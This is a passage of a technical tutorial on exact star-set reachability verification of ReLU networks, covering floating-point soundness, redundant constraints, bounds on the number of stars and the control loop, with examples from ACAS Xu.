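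A program may drop these thin pieces if the input region has an interior and the activation function is continuous. The remaining pieces still cover the whole region, because they include their boundaries and every point in a dropped piece is a limit of points in the remaining ones. The remaining piece that contains such a point gives the same output for it. Whether a piece is thin depends on its region of $\alpha$, not on the shape of its output. $\Theta_4$ has only a segment as its output, but its region has an area of 1.1875, so it is not thin.

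The rule fails if the input set itself is flat, which can happen when a property fixes one input at a single value but the program still assigns it a predicate variable. Then no piece has an interior, so the rule would drop them all. The program should first move the fixed value into the centre $c$ and remove the variable.

A single LP can distinguish empty, thin and ordinary regions. It looks for the largest ball that fits into the region:

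$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k\alpha + \lVert C_k \rVert\, r \le d_k \text{ for every row } k,$$

where $\lVert C_k \rVert$ is the length of row $k$ and $r$ may be negative. For $\Theta_5$ the result is about 0.31. For the line segments above it is 0, and for the two empty stars it is about $-0.53$.

If a program drops the pieces with $r = 0$, its star count no longer depends on how its sign test treats zero. Splitting only when $l_i < 0 < u_i$ gives the same count without this LP, because both halves of such a split have a nonempty interior whenever the original star does.

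### Redundant constraints

A constraint is redundant if the other constraints imply it. To check row $k$, a program leaves it out and maximises $C_k\alpha$ under the rest. If the maximum is at most $d_k$, the row is redundant. For $\Theta_5$, the maximum of $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ without the constraint $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$ is $-0.5$, so this constraint is redundant. The program has to remove constraints one at a time, because if two rows are identical, each is redundant while the other is present, but removing both can enlarge the star.

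Some cases need no LP. When two rows point in the same direction, as $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$ do, only the tighter one matters. The box helps too. Simple contraction gives $\Theta_5$ the box $[-1, 0.5]^2$, which shows that $\alpha_1 \le 1$ is redundant. But the box's lower limit of $-1$ comes from the constraint $-\alpha_1 \le 1$ itself, so it cannot show that this one is redundant. (It is, because $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge -1$ in this star.)

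Removing every redundant constraint from an ACAS Xu output star takes up to 310 LPs. This makes little sense at the end of the network, where few LPs remain to speed up. For property φ9, Bak and colleagues' program found 338,600 paths through the network, each ending in one output star. The forbidden region consists of four halfspaces, one for each advisory that might score as low as "strong left", so testing all the stars takes about 1.4 million LPs. Removing their redundant constraints first could take up to 105 million more.

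Removing redundant constraints is more useful earlier, because a constraint that is redundant in a star stays redundant in all its pieces, and removing it makes every later LP on those pieces smaller. But stars in the early layers have few constraints to remove. Removing them once per layer might be a reasonable compromise, but neither Tran and colleagues nor Bak and colleagues include such a step, so their timings don't show where it would save time overall.

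In floating-point arithmetic, whether a constraint counts as redundant also depends on the tolerance. mpt4py, a Python library for polyhedra, has a default tolerance of $10^{-6}$ for redundancy elimination and $10^{-8}$ for treating a number as zero. If a program removes a cut that still excluded a sliver, the star gains some inputs from the neighbouring piece. For these inputs, $z_i$ is slightly on the wrong side of zero, so the star's formula gives a slightly wrong value for coordinate $i$.

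### Rounding in the solver

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic. LP solvers usually work in floating point and accept a solution that violates a constraint by up to a small tolerance, often around $10^{-6}$. They can therefore give wrong results for very thin stars.

Over the example square, the neuron $z = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 2 + 10^{-7}$ is positive only in a tiny triangle at the corner $(1,1)$, where it reaches $10^{-7}$. If rounding makes this triangle look empty, a program that has already split the star will discard it and lose the inputs in it. A program that tests the sign before splitting will instead treat the neuron as inactive, which keeps those inputs but sets outputs of up to $10^{-7}$ to zero.

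Either mistake can make a "safe" verdict wrong if the missing outputs were the only forbidden ones. This normally requires a property that holds or fails by a tiny margin. Large weights make it easier, since a later weight of $10^8$ would turn the missing $10^{-7}$ into 10. Numerical errors in solvers can also be exploited. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites 2021 work by Zombori and colleagues that did this with a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are LPs with some whole-number variables.

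The opposite mistake, keeping an empty star, wastes time but does not hide a violation. It could produce a false counterexample, which the program can catch by running the network on that input. So when a result is within the tolerance of zero, it is safer to treat the neuron as unstable and keep both halves.

Bak and colleagues did not account for floating-point rounding, mainly because they lacked a fast LP solver that rounds each bound outwards, in the direction that keeps it valid. They note that some geometric tools handle rounding soundly, but that Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV also rely on numerical LP solvers.

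It is possible to get a safe bound from an ordinary solver by using its multipliers. Let $\lambda$ be any row of non-negative numbers, one per constraint. Every $\alpha$ in the star satisfies $\lambda C\alpha \le \lambda d$, so

$$V_i\alpha = (V_i + \lambda C)\alpha - \lambda C\alpha \;\ge\; \min_{\alpha \in \text{box}} (V_i + \lambda C)\alpha \;-\; \lambda d.$$

The minimum over the box is a simple sum, which a program can round downwards. The bound holds even if the solver's multipliers are slightly wrong, though it is a little looser. For neuron 3 on the side where $z_1 \ge 0$, the correct multiplier for the cut is 1, which gives $z_3 \ge 1.5$. With a multiplier of 0.999 and the original box $[-1,1]^2$, the bound is $z_3 \ge 1.497$, which still proves that the neuron is active.

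The same idea can confirm that a star is empty. If the smallest value of $\lambda C\alpha$ over the box is greater than $\lambda d$, no point of the box satisfies the predicate. These checks protect against solver errors, but not against rounding errors in $c$, $V$ and the constraints, which the program also computes in floating point.

### The network that actually runs

A verifier with perfect arithmetic would still analyse the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, and the result depends on their order. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which equals 0 in double precision when evaluated from left to right with rounding down, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ equals 1.

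They used such differences to build networks that detect the precision or order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested. An exact output set for the real-number network therefore doesn't guarantee the network's output on every computer that runs it. The attacks were deliberate, so they are not evidence of how often an ordinary network would behave differently enough to matter.

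An alternative is to verify the program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verification tools for this purpose and notes that they scale poorly to large networks, which leads practitioners to return to infinite-precision models. PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool in the 2026 verification competition, offers floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

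The competition changed its counterexample checks in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to a relaxed version of it.

Under the new rules, the input must satisfy the original constraints with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which executes networks stored in the ONNX format. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample counts as correct. If the output meets them only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise tools that proved the property. An incorrect answer loses a tool 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

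Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid in one environment and invalid in another. Fixing the software version makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends on how that environment rounds.

Under this rule, a star-based tool may need to adjust an LP solution before submitting it, because the solution can lie slightly outside the input box or move outside it when converted to single precision. The tool should therefore clip the converted input to the box and run the network again. It also helps to look for the point that violates the property by the largest margin, instead of accepting the first violation the solver finds.

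### Testing an implementation

The following tests catch different kinds of mistakes:

1. **Sampled inputs must land in an output star.** Choose random values of $\alpha$ from the input set and check that at least one output star allows each of them. This only requires evaluating the constraints, so it needs no LP. It finds missing pieces, but not reliably if they are small. A piece that takes up a millionth of the input set has about a 99% chance of escaping 10,000 random samples, so it is worth adding samples close to the cuts.
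2. **Points from every star must map correctly.** Take several values of $\alpha$ from each output star, including some near its corners, run the network on the corresponding inputs and compare the results with $c + V\alpha$. Allow a small difference for rounding. This catches wrong projections and missing constraints, even in stars that random sampling would rarely reach.
3. **Sampled pre-activations must lie within the computed bounds.** If one does not, the first neuron where this happens shows where to look for the error. The competition tool ACT makes a similar comparison between sampled runs and its computed bounds.
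4. **Star counts should agree.** On φ9, Bak and colleagues' program and NNV both reported 338,600 paths. Antal and colleagues compared their general method with their ReLU-specific one on 90 ACAS Xu instances and found identical star counts and verdicts. Agreement between separate programs is stronger evidence, since two methods in the same program can share a bug. Before comparing, remove empty and thin pieces. Changing the order of the neurons within a layer should not change the count either.
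5. **Counterexamples must work on the real network.** Antal and colleagues did this for a network that controls a thermostat. They took an input from the set that their analysis had marked as unsafe, ran the network and got the forbidden output: the heater stayed on at a temperature between 22 and 23 °C.
6. **Verdicts should agree with those of other methods.** Bak and colleagues found consistent results among their program, Marabou, Neurify and NNV on the ACAS Xu instances. A matching verdict is weaker evidence than a matching count, because a program can miss many safe pieces and still give the right answer.

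## How many stars a layer produces

If $u$ neurons are unstable over the input star, the list of stars can double at most $u$ times, so the layer produces at most $2^u$ stars. The example layer has three unstable neurons, so the bound is 8, but it produces only 6 stars. The gap becomes much larger with more neurons because most combinations of signs never occur.

### A bound from the geometry of the cuts

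In the space of the predicate variables, each unstable neuron corresponds to a hyperplane, the set of points where $c_i + V_i\alpha = 0$. In two dimensions this is a line and in three dimensions a plane. The number of stars therefore depends on how many regions $u$ hyperplanes can cut an $m$-dimensional space into. The classical answer is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{u}{i}.$$

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) credits the result to Zaslavsky (1975). The number of regions reaches the bound when the hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that shifting them slightly does not change the number of regions.

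The proof adds the hyperplanes one at a time. Let $R(u, m)$ be the largest possible number of regions, and suppose $u - 1$ hyperplanes are already in place when we add another one, $H$. Every existing region is convex, so $H$ cuts it into at most two parts. The number of new regions is therefore the number of old regions that $H$ passes through. This is also the number of parts into which the old hyperplanes divide $H$ itself. Since $H$ has dimension $m - 1$ and at most $u - 1$ hyperplanes cross it,

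$$R(u, m) \le R(u-1, m) + R(u-1, m-1).$$

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of dimension zero is a single point, so $R(0, m) = R(u, 0) = 1$. The formula follows by induction from Pascal's rule, $\binom{u-1}{i} + \binom{u-1}{i-1} = \binom{u}{i}$.

The star's own constraints cannot increase the number of stars, because the predicate describes a convex set, and its overlap with a convex region is either empty or a single convex piece.

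For the example layer, $u = 3$ and $m = 2$ give $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. The line of neuron 1 cuts the square into two regions. The line of neuron 2 crosses it once, so it has two parts and adds two regions, which makes four. The line of neuron 3, $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = -0.5$, is parallel to the line of neuron 1, so it crosses only the line of neuron 2 and adds two regions, which makes six. A third line in general position would cross both earlier lines, have three parts and bring the total to seven.

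The difference between the two bounds is much larger for an ACAS Xu layer. With five predicate variables and 50 unstable neurons, the geometric bound is

$$1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 + 230{,}300 + 2{,}118{,}760 = 2{,}369{,}936$$

stars per input star, while $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$.

For a fixed $m$, the bound grows roughly like $u^m/m!$. Doubling the number of unstable neurons from 50 to 100 multiplies the ACAS Xu figure by about 33, while $2^u$ grows from $2^{50}$ to $2^{100}$. If $u$ is no larger than $m$, the sum equals $2^u$. An input set that perturbs all 784 pixels of a small image independently has 784 predicate variables, so the geometric bound gives no improvement for any layer with up to 784 unstable neurons.

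A large $m$ matters less if the star is flat. Serra and colleagues show that the rank of the weight matrix can replace the dimension in the sum. For a star, the corresponding quantity is the rank of the rows $V_i$ of the unstable neurons. If earlier layers have reduced a star to a line segment, these rows are multiples of each other and the cuts are parallel, so $u$ unstable neurons produce at most $u + 1$ pieces, however many predicate variables there are.

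### Bounds for several layers

The next layer applies the same steps to each output star, which still has $m$ predicate variables. Multiplying the bounds for the individual layers gives a bound for a network with $L$ layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$:

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n_l}{i}.$$

For the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, this is about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$, compared with $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, sign combinations.

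The product bound overestimates the number of stars partly because ReLU lowers the dimension of some stars, which then split into fewer pieces. Suppose a second layer with four neurons follows the example layer. It can split a two-dimensional star into at most $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ pieces and a segment into at most 5, but it cannot split a point. The example layer outputs two polygons, three segments and a point, so the second layer can produce at most $2 \cdot 11 + 3 \cdot 5 + 1 = 38$ stars, while the product bound is $7 \cdot 11 = 77$.

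Serra and colleagues turn this observation into a bound that needs only the widths of the layers. A region on which $k$ neurons of a layer are active has an image of dimension at most $k$, and later layers can never raise the dimension again. Let $B_l(d)$ limit the number of pieces that layer $l$ and all later layers can make of a region whose image has dimension $d$. After the last layer nothing more is cut, so $B_{L+1}(d) = 1$. For the earlier layers,

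$$B_l(d) = \sum_{q=0}^{\min(d,\, n_l)} \binom{n_l}{q}\, B_{l+1}\big(\min(d,\, n_l - q)\big),$$

and the bound for a network with $n_0$ inputs is $B_1(n_0)$. The number $q$ stands for the inactive neurons in layer $l$, so $n_l - q$ neurons are active and limit the dimension in all later layers.

If we count only the three unstable neurons of the example layer, then $n_0 = 2$, $n_1 = 3$ and $n_2 = 4$. The bound allows one region with three active neurons, three regions with two, and three with one. The first four regions can have two-dimensional images and the other three only one-dimensional images, so the bound is $4 \cdot 11 + 3 \cdot 5 = 59$.

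Hinz and van de Geer (2018), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, track the dimensions through the network. For each layer they keep a histogram of how many regions have an image of dimension 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the example layer, the histogram is $(1, 3, 2)$. A matrix converts the worst possible histogram of one layer into the worst possible histogram of the next. The product bound and the bound of Serra and colleagues follow as special cases.

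The histogram depends on which side of each hyperplane is active. For example, three lines that enclose a triangle divide the plane into seven regions. If all three neurons are inactive inside the triangle, the histogram is $(1, 3, 3)$, and a second layer with four neurons produces at most 49 stars. If all three are active inside, the histogram is $(0, 3, 4)$, and the second layer produces at most 59. *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions* (2021) calls the inactive case a "cold center" and uses such histograms to tighten the bounds further.

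A narrow layer near the input limits how many regions the later layers can produce, which Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck effect. For two hidden layers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons, and an input with at least as many dimensions as either layer has neurons, their bound simplifies to $\sum_{j=0}^{n_1} \binom{n_1+n_2}{j}$. With 784 inputs, the bound is 3,096,514 regions if the first layer has 12 neurons and the second has 10, but 1,744,436 if the first has 10 and the second has 12. When they trained networks with 22 hidden neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and counted the regions exactly with mixed-integer programming, the counts showed a similar asymmetry.

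For ACAS Xu, the refined bound is still $1.8 \times 10^{38}$. A region loses dimensions only if fewer than 5 of the 50 neurons in some layer are active, and in the bound's worst case at least 45 are active.

Better proofs could not lower this figure by much. Serra and colleagues also construct networks with many regions, about $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ for the ACAS Xu layer widths. Rescaling the first layer's weights can move all these regions into any given box, so restricting the inputs does not help either. Any bound that uses only the layer widths and the number of inputs must therefore be at least this large, and a smaller bound has to use the weights too.

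### Counts in typical networks

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that networks with random initial weights have, on average, at most roughly $N^{n_0}$ activation patterns, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $n_0$ is the number of inputs. This bound does not depend on depth. In their experiments, it described the count well before and during training, even when they trained the networks to memorise data, which should increase the number of patterns. For 300 neurons and five inputs, $N^{n_0}$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$, about 26 orders of magnitude below the product bound.

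For a network with a single input, Serra and colleagues prove that the largest possible number of regions is exactly the product of the values $n_l + 1$, provided each layer has at least three neurons. Six layers of 50 neurons can therefore cut a line into $51^6$ pieces, or about 18 billion. However, *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) cites a result of Hanin and Rolnick that the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons. This suggests hundreds of pieces for the same 300 neurons.

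Exact counts of trained networks fit this picture. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and listed every region over the whole input space. The table shows their average counts for five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, next to the product bound and the maximum for a single layer with the same total number of neurons:

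| Hidden layers | Product bound | Maximum for one layer of the same total size | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | $4.7 \times 10^{7}$ | 242,825 | 269,000 |
| 3 | $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 1,925,357 | 1,780,000 |
| 4 | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 8,303,633 | 5,030,000 |

With one layer, the networks reach the bound because hyperplanes with trained weights are almost always in general position. With four layers, the product bound is more than 400 million times the actual number of stars, which is within a factor of two of the single-layer maximum. In these networks, the number of stars depended far more on the total number of neurons than on how they were divided into layers.

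A single layer with 300 neurons and five inputs can produce at most about $2 \times 10^{10}$ stars. This is a rough guide to the number of stars for the entire input space of the ACAS Xu networks if they behave like the smaller networks, which had at most 64 neurons and performed a different task.

### Counts observed on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues and Bak and colleagues report star counts for some of the ACAS Xu properties. The last column expresses each count as a power of two, so the exponent is the number of neurons that could switch freely and independently to give the same count:

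| Property, network | Input set | Output stars | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ4, 2-8 | Intruder straight ahead, narrow ranges | 421 | $2^{8.7}$ |
| φ9, 3-3 | Intruder nearby | 338,600 | $2^{18.4}$ |
| φ2, 4-2 | Intruder distant and much slower, any angle | 484,555 | $2^{18.9}$ |
| φ7, 1-9 | Entire input space | Hundreds of millions explored | Over $2^{26}$ |

Tran and colleagues call the property in the first row φ3. The count in the last row is incomplete because the program stopped when it found a violation.

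The six layers together produce 484,555 stars for φ2 on network 4-2, about a fifth of the bound for the first layer. On average, each layer multiplies the number of stars by about 9, while the bound is a factor of 2.4 million. For φ4, with 421 stars, the average factor is below 3.

These are only four instances, and researchers picked them for particular reasons. Bak and colleagues, for example, chose φ2 on network 4-2 to test parallel computing because it was hard. The counts show what range to expect on ACAS Xu, but not what is typical for other networks with 300 neurons.

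### What raises or lowers the count

The theoretical results above mostly count regions over the whole input space. A verifier only deals with the regions that meet its input set, so the number of stars depends heavily on the size of that set. Suppose that halving the sides of a five-dimensional box halves the number of hyperplanes crossing it, from 50 to 25. The single-layer bound then falls by a factor of about 35, from 2,369,936 to 68,406. If the box is small enough to fit between the hyperplanes, every neuron is stable and the output is one star. Dividing an input set into smaller boxes does not reduce the total number of stars, however. Each box produces fewer stars, but a region that crosses a border between boxes is counted once in each box it meets.

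The number of inputs matters even more for large networks. In experiments by Gaines and Bi, going from four to five inputs multiplied the number of regions by 2.7 for one layer of 16 neurons and by about 8 for four layers. For a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained on California house prices, they could not list all the regions and stopped after 8 million.

Image networks have hundreds of inputs, so their star counts can grow quickly as the perturbation grows. Tran and colleagues tested an MNIST network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons. The exact method succeeded when every normalised pixel value could change by up to 0.0058. For larger changes, it produced more stars than the available memory could hold. Bak and colleagues successfully analysed networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the perturbations were small enough, but they consider path enumeration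 the wrong approach for such networks.

Adding neurons to a layer adds hyperplanes, which raises the count polynomially when the number of inputs is fixed. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) summarises the usual worst-case result that the maximum number of regions grows polynomially with the width and exponentially with the number of layers. But Serra and colleagues show that if a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can produce more regions than several equal layers with the same total number of neurons. The table above suggests that in trained networks with few inputs, depth may have little effect beyond the neurons it adds.

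The most direct way to reduce the number of stars is to have fewer unstable neurons. If only 10 of the 50 neurons in an ACAS Xu layer were unstable over each star, the layer would produce at most 638 stars per input star instead of 2,369,936. Training can help, for example by penalizing neurons whose lower and upper bounds over a small box around a training input have opposite signs. This pushes the hyperplanes away from the data, but too strong a penalty makes the network nearly linear around each input and may reduce accuracy. Ordinary training is not a reliable substitute, because Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of patterns stayed close to their bound during training.

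Treating neurons that rarely switch as fixed would also reduce the count, but the result would no longer be exact. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* does this to estimate the probabilities of activation patterns. It considers both states of a neuron only if the entropy of its state is high enough. If $\tau_1$ of the $n_1$ neurons in the first layer meet this threshold, the number of patterns for that layer falls from $2^{n_1}$ to $2^{\tau_1}$. This is reasonable for estimating probabilities, but a verifier cannot ignore a neuron that changes state for only one input in a million, because that input may be the only violation.

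### What the count measures

If the input set has an interior and the program keeps no empty or lower-dimensional pieces, the number of output stars equals the number of activation patterns that occur on full-dimensional parts of the input set. This number therefore reflects how the network divides its inputs and gives little information about the shape of the output set.

In the example layer, $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_3$ together cover the whole output set. These two stars would be enough to check a safety property, and dropping the other four would leave the next layer with two input stars to process instead of six. Stars can also overlap in less obvious ways, since a network may map two distant groups of inputs to the same outputs.

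Finding such redundant stars is generally hard. Many values of $\alpha$ can produce the same output point, so comparing the predicates of two stars does not show whether one output contains the other. Checking containment between affine images of polytopes is itself hard, and a program would have to do it for many pairs of stars.

Dropping the redundant stars would also lose the link from outputs back to inputs. Suppose the forbidden region for the example layer contains only the origin. The pentagon $\Theta_3$ has a corner there, so a verifier that keeps only $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_3$ still finds the violation. But within $\Theta_3$, only the input $\alpha = (-0.25, -0.25)$ leads to the origin, while every input in the region of $\Theta_6$, which covers 14% of the square, leads there.

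With all the stars in place, finding every unsafe input is simple. Let the input star have centre $c$ and basis matrix $V$, and let $\bar P_i$ be the predicate of output star $i$ together with the constraints of the forbidden region, rewritten in terms of $\alpha$. Since all the stars share the same predicate variables, the set of all unsafe inputs is

$$\bigcup_i \,(c, V, \bar P_i),$$

where the union covers every $i$ for which $\bar P_i$ has a solution. Tran and colleagues prove this and test it on network 2-8. They keep the inputs of φ4 but forbid outputs with a clear-of-conflict score of at least 15.8 and a strong-right score of at most 15.09. Of the 421 output stars, 60 reach this region, and the corresponding 60 input stars contain every counterexample. Constructing them took about a second once the output stars were available.

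Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, do the same kind of backtracking with another exact representation, which stores the corners and faces of each polytope. They use the backtracking for debugging, since it shows which pixels and ranges of values cause a misclassification.

Researchers who study the expressive power of networks often count linear regions, which differ slightly from stars. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature that do not always give the same number. Some are based on activation patterns, and others on the pieces of the function the network computes. There are always at least as many activation patterns as pieces.

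One of their examples is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons that computes

$$f(x, y) = \max(-y, \min(0, -x)).$$

The function has three affine pieces, with the values $0$, $-x$ and $-y$, but exact splitting gives five stars for a square around the origin. The first layer cuts along both axes and produces four stars. The second layer then cuts the quarter where $x$ and $y$ are both positive along the line $x = y$. Along parts of two of these cuts, the stars on both sides compute the same output formula.

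*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that neighbouring activation regions always have different slopes and describes this as true for almost all weights. But if all the neurons of a later layer are inactive on both sides of a cut, the network's output is constant across the cut, even after small changes to the weights. In such parts of the input set, the number of stars overstates the complexity of the final output.

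### Worst-case complexity

Tran and colleagues state that verifying a network with $N$ neurons requires solving at most $2^N$ feasibility problems, one for each possible output star. They add that the number is usually much smaller in practice. Each problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from how many there are.

This fits the proof in *Reluplex* that checking a linear property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. The question here is whether a violation exists, and an activation pattern that contains one is such a proof because a single LP can confirm it. Finding that pattern is hard. If the network is safe, no such pattern exists, so the exact star method has to check every non-empty one.

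Although verification is NP-complete, a method may not have to examine all these patterns. An over-approximation, for example, may prove a large group of them safe in one step. Fast methods may also exist for restricted kinds of networks. The NP-completeness proof in *Reluplex* encodes 3-SAT formulas, which are logical formulas whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* points out that this encoding needs one network input for each logical variable. The proof therefore shows that verification is hard as the number of inputs grows, but it does not cover networks whose number of inputs stays fixed while the number of neurons grows.

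For a single hidden layer, the same paper proves that verification takes polynomial time in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. The algorithm lists the regions between the neurons' hyperplanes and solves one LP per region for each output constraint. Its running time is still exponential in the number of inputs, so the result does not contradict *Reluplex*.

Exact splitting has the same property, as long as the program never splits empty stars. With $m$ fixed, one layer produces at most about $u^m$ stars, and each needs a limited number of LPs. For $L$ layers of width $n$, the product bound grows no faster than a multiple of $n^{Lm}$, which is polynomial in the width if both $m$ and $L$ are fixed. But each additional layer raises the exponent by $m$. With six layers and five inputs the exponent is 30, so the bound guarantees little in practice.

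Knowing the number of stars before starting a long computation would help, but counting them exactly is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even for one hidden layer, counting linear regions is #P-hard under all six definitions. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and researchers generally believe that its hardest members have no polynomial-time algorithm. The hyperplanes in the proof all pass through the origin, so every region reaches the origin and a box around the origin meets all of them. The result therefore also applies to counting stars for a bounded input set. As with verification, the hardness depends on a growing number of inputs.

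Sampling can give an estimate. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, add random constraints to a mixed-integer model of the trained network and check whether any activation patterns remain. The more constraints it takes to eliminate them all, the more patterns there probably were. This gives a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. In their tests, the method was much faster than exact counting, and the bound was of a similar order of magnitude to the exact count. They also derive an upper bound from the trained weights. This bound improves on the width-based bounds most when some layers are narrow.

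## From one layer to a whole network

A layer in the middle of a network usually receives many stars, because the layers before it have split the input. Tran and colleagues run the one-layer procedure on each incoming star, collect all the output stars in a list, and pass that list to the next layer.

The procedure can treat each star separately because a layer's function $f$ acts on one point at a time. If two stars $A$ and $B$ enter the layer, the output is $f(A \cup B) = f(A) \cup f(B)$. If the union of the incoming stars is exactly the set of reachable outputs of the previous layer, the union of the outgoing stars is exactly the set of reachable outputs of this one. By induction, the union is also exact after the last layer.

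The predicate variables also keep their meaning from layer to layer. Suppose the input star has centre $c$ and basis matrix $V$, and a later star has centre $c'$ and basis matrix $V'$. If $\alpha$ satisfies the later star's predicate, then the layers so far map the input $c + V\alpha$ to $c' + V'\alpha$.

### A second layer for the example

Suppose that the four outputs of the example layer go into a second layer with one neuron:

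$$w = y_2 - y_3 + 0.5, \qquad v = \max(0, w).$$

Its weight matrix is $(0, 1, -1, 0)$ and its bias is 0.5. For $\Theta_3$, the new centre is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$ and the new basis matrix is $(1,-1) - (1,1) = (0,-2)$, so $w = -2\alpha_2$. The star now has one coordinate instead of four, but it keeps its two predicate variables and its seven constraints. The same calculation for all six stars gives:

| Star | $w$ | Range | Status of the neuron |
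|---|---|---|---|
| $\Theta_1$ | $-2\alpha_2$ | −2 to 0 | Inactive |
| $\Theta_2$ | $-\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ | −2 to −1 | Inactive |
| $\Theta_3$ | $-2\alpha_2$ | −1 to 2 | Unstable |
| $\Theta_4$ | $-\alpha_1-\alpha_2$ | −1 to 0.5 | Unstable |
| $\Theta_5$ | $\alpha_1-\alpha_2+0.5$ | 0.5 to 2 | Active |
| $\Theta_6$ | $0.5$ | 0.5 | Active |

Two of the six stars split, so the network has eight output stars. The cut runs along $\alpha_2 = 0$ in $\Theta_3$ and along $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0$ in $\Theta_4$. Each first-layer neuron cut the whole square along one straight line, but the second-layer cut bends where it crosses from one star into another. Its two parts meet at the origin because the network is continuous.

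### Stars in a control loop

Since every star is written in terms of $\alpha$, a program can also combine a network's output with its input. Tran and colleagues use this in NNV for a cruise-control system, in which a network chooses a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. If the state is $c_x + V_x\alpha$, the network's output is $c_u + V_u\alpha$, and the next state is $Ax + Bu$, then the next state is

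$$(Ac_x + Bc_u) + (AV_x + BV_u)\alpha.$$

This is again a star with the same predicate, and it becomes the input for the next time step. If the program had stored the state and the output as two separate sets, it would have lost the information about which output belongs to which state. The formula applies only to a linear model of the car. For a nonlinear model, NNV can only over-approximate.

### What to store for each star

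Bak and colleagues organise the computation around a waiting list. At the start, the list contains only the input star. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Remove one star from the list.
2. If the star has passed all neurons of its current layer, apply the weights and bias of the next layer. If there is no next layer, test the star against the forbidden region instead.
3. Otherwise, or after applying the weights, carry out the step for the next neuron.
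4. Put the resulting star back on the list, or both halves if it split.

A star always returns to the list further along in the network than before, so the loop must end.

The published pseudocode applies ReLU in every layer, including the last. The ACAS Xu networks have no ReLU on their five scores, so a program for them has to skip the neuron steps in the output layer. Otherwise, all negative scores become zero, which can create ties for the lowest score. The forbidden region of φ3 includes such ties, so the program can report false violations.

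For each star on the list, the fully optimised program stores the following:

| Stored item | Purpose | Change when the star enters the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and neuron number | Shows where to continue | Moves to the first neuron of the new layer |
| Centre and basis matrix | Give the points of the star | Become $Wc + b$ and $WV$ |
| Predicate | Gives the allowed values of $\alpha$ | None |
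| Witness point | Shows which bound to compute first | None, if stored as $\hat\alpha$ |
| Box around $\alpha$ | Settles some signs without an LP | None |
| Saved neuron bounds | Avoid repeated sign tests | Replaced by bounds for the new neurons |

Only early bounding needs the last item. These items and the network's weights are enough to continue the computation from that point, so the program can leave a star on the list indefinitely or pass it to another processor.

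### Finishing a layer or finishing a path

The order in which the program takes stars from the list affects memory use and how soon it finds the first violation, but not the output set. In breadth-first order, the program always takes the star that has progressed least through the network, so it finishes each layer before starting the next. The original method of Tran and colleagues works roughly this way. In depth-first order, the program takes the star that has progressed furthest and follows it to the output before returning to the others.

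Suppose outputs $v \ge 1.5$ are forbidden in the example network, and a depth-first program always continues with the positive half of a split. It finishes $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ first, both safe. Next it reaches the positive half of $\Theta_3$, where $v$ goes up to 2, and stops. By then it has done 12 neuron steps and has never held more than four stars. A breadth-first program does all 19 neuron steps before it tests its first output star, and by then it holds all eight.

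The difference in memory is much greater in larger networks. Breadth-first order stores every star of a layer at once, which can be up to 484,555 stars for φ2 on ACAS Xu network 4-2. A star with the maximum of 310 constraints takes about 17 kilobytes in double precision, so the list could need up to 8 gigabytes. In depth-first order, each split on the current path leaves at most one star to process later. With 300 neurons, the program never holds more than 301 stars, or about 5 megabytes. Both figures are upper limits, because stars usually have fewer constraints than the maximum.

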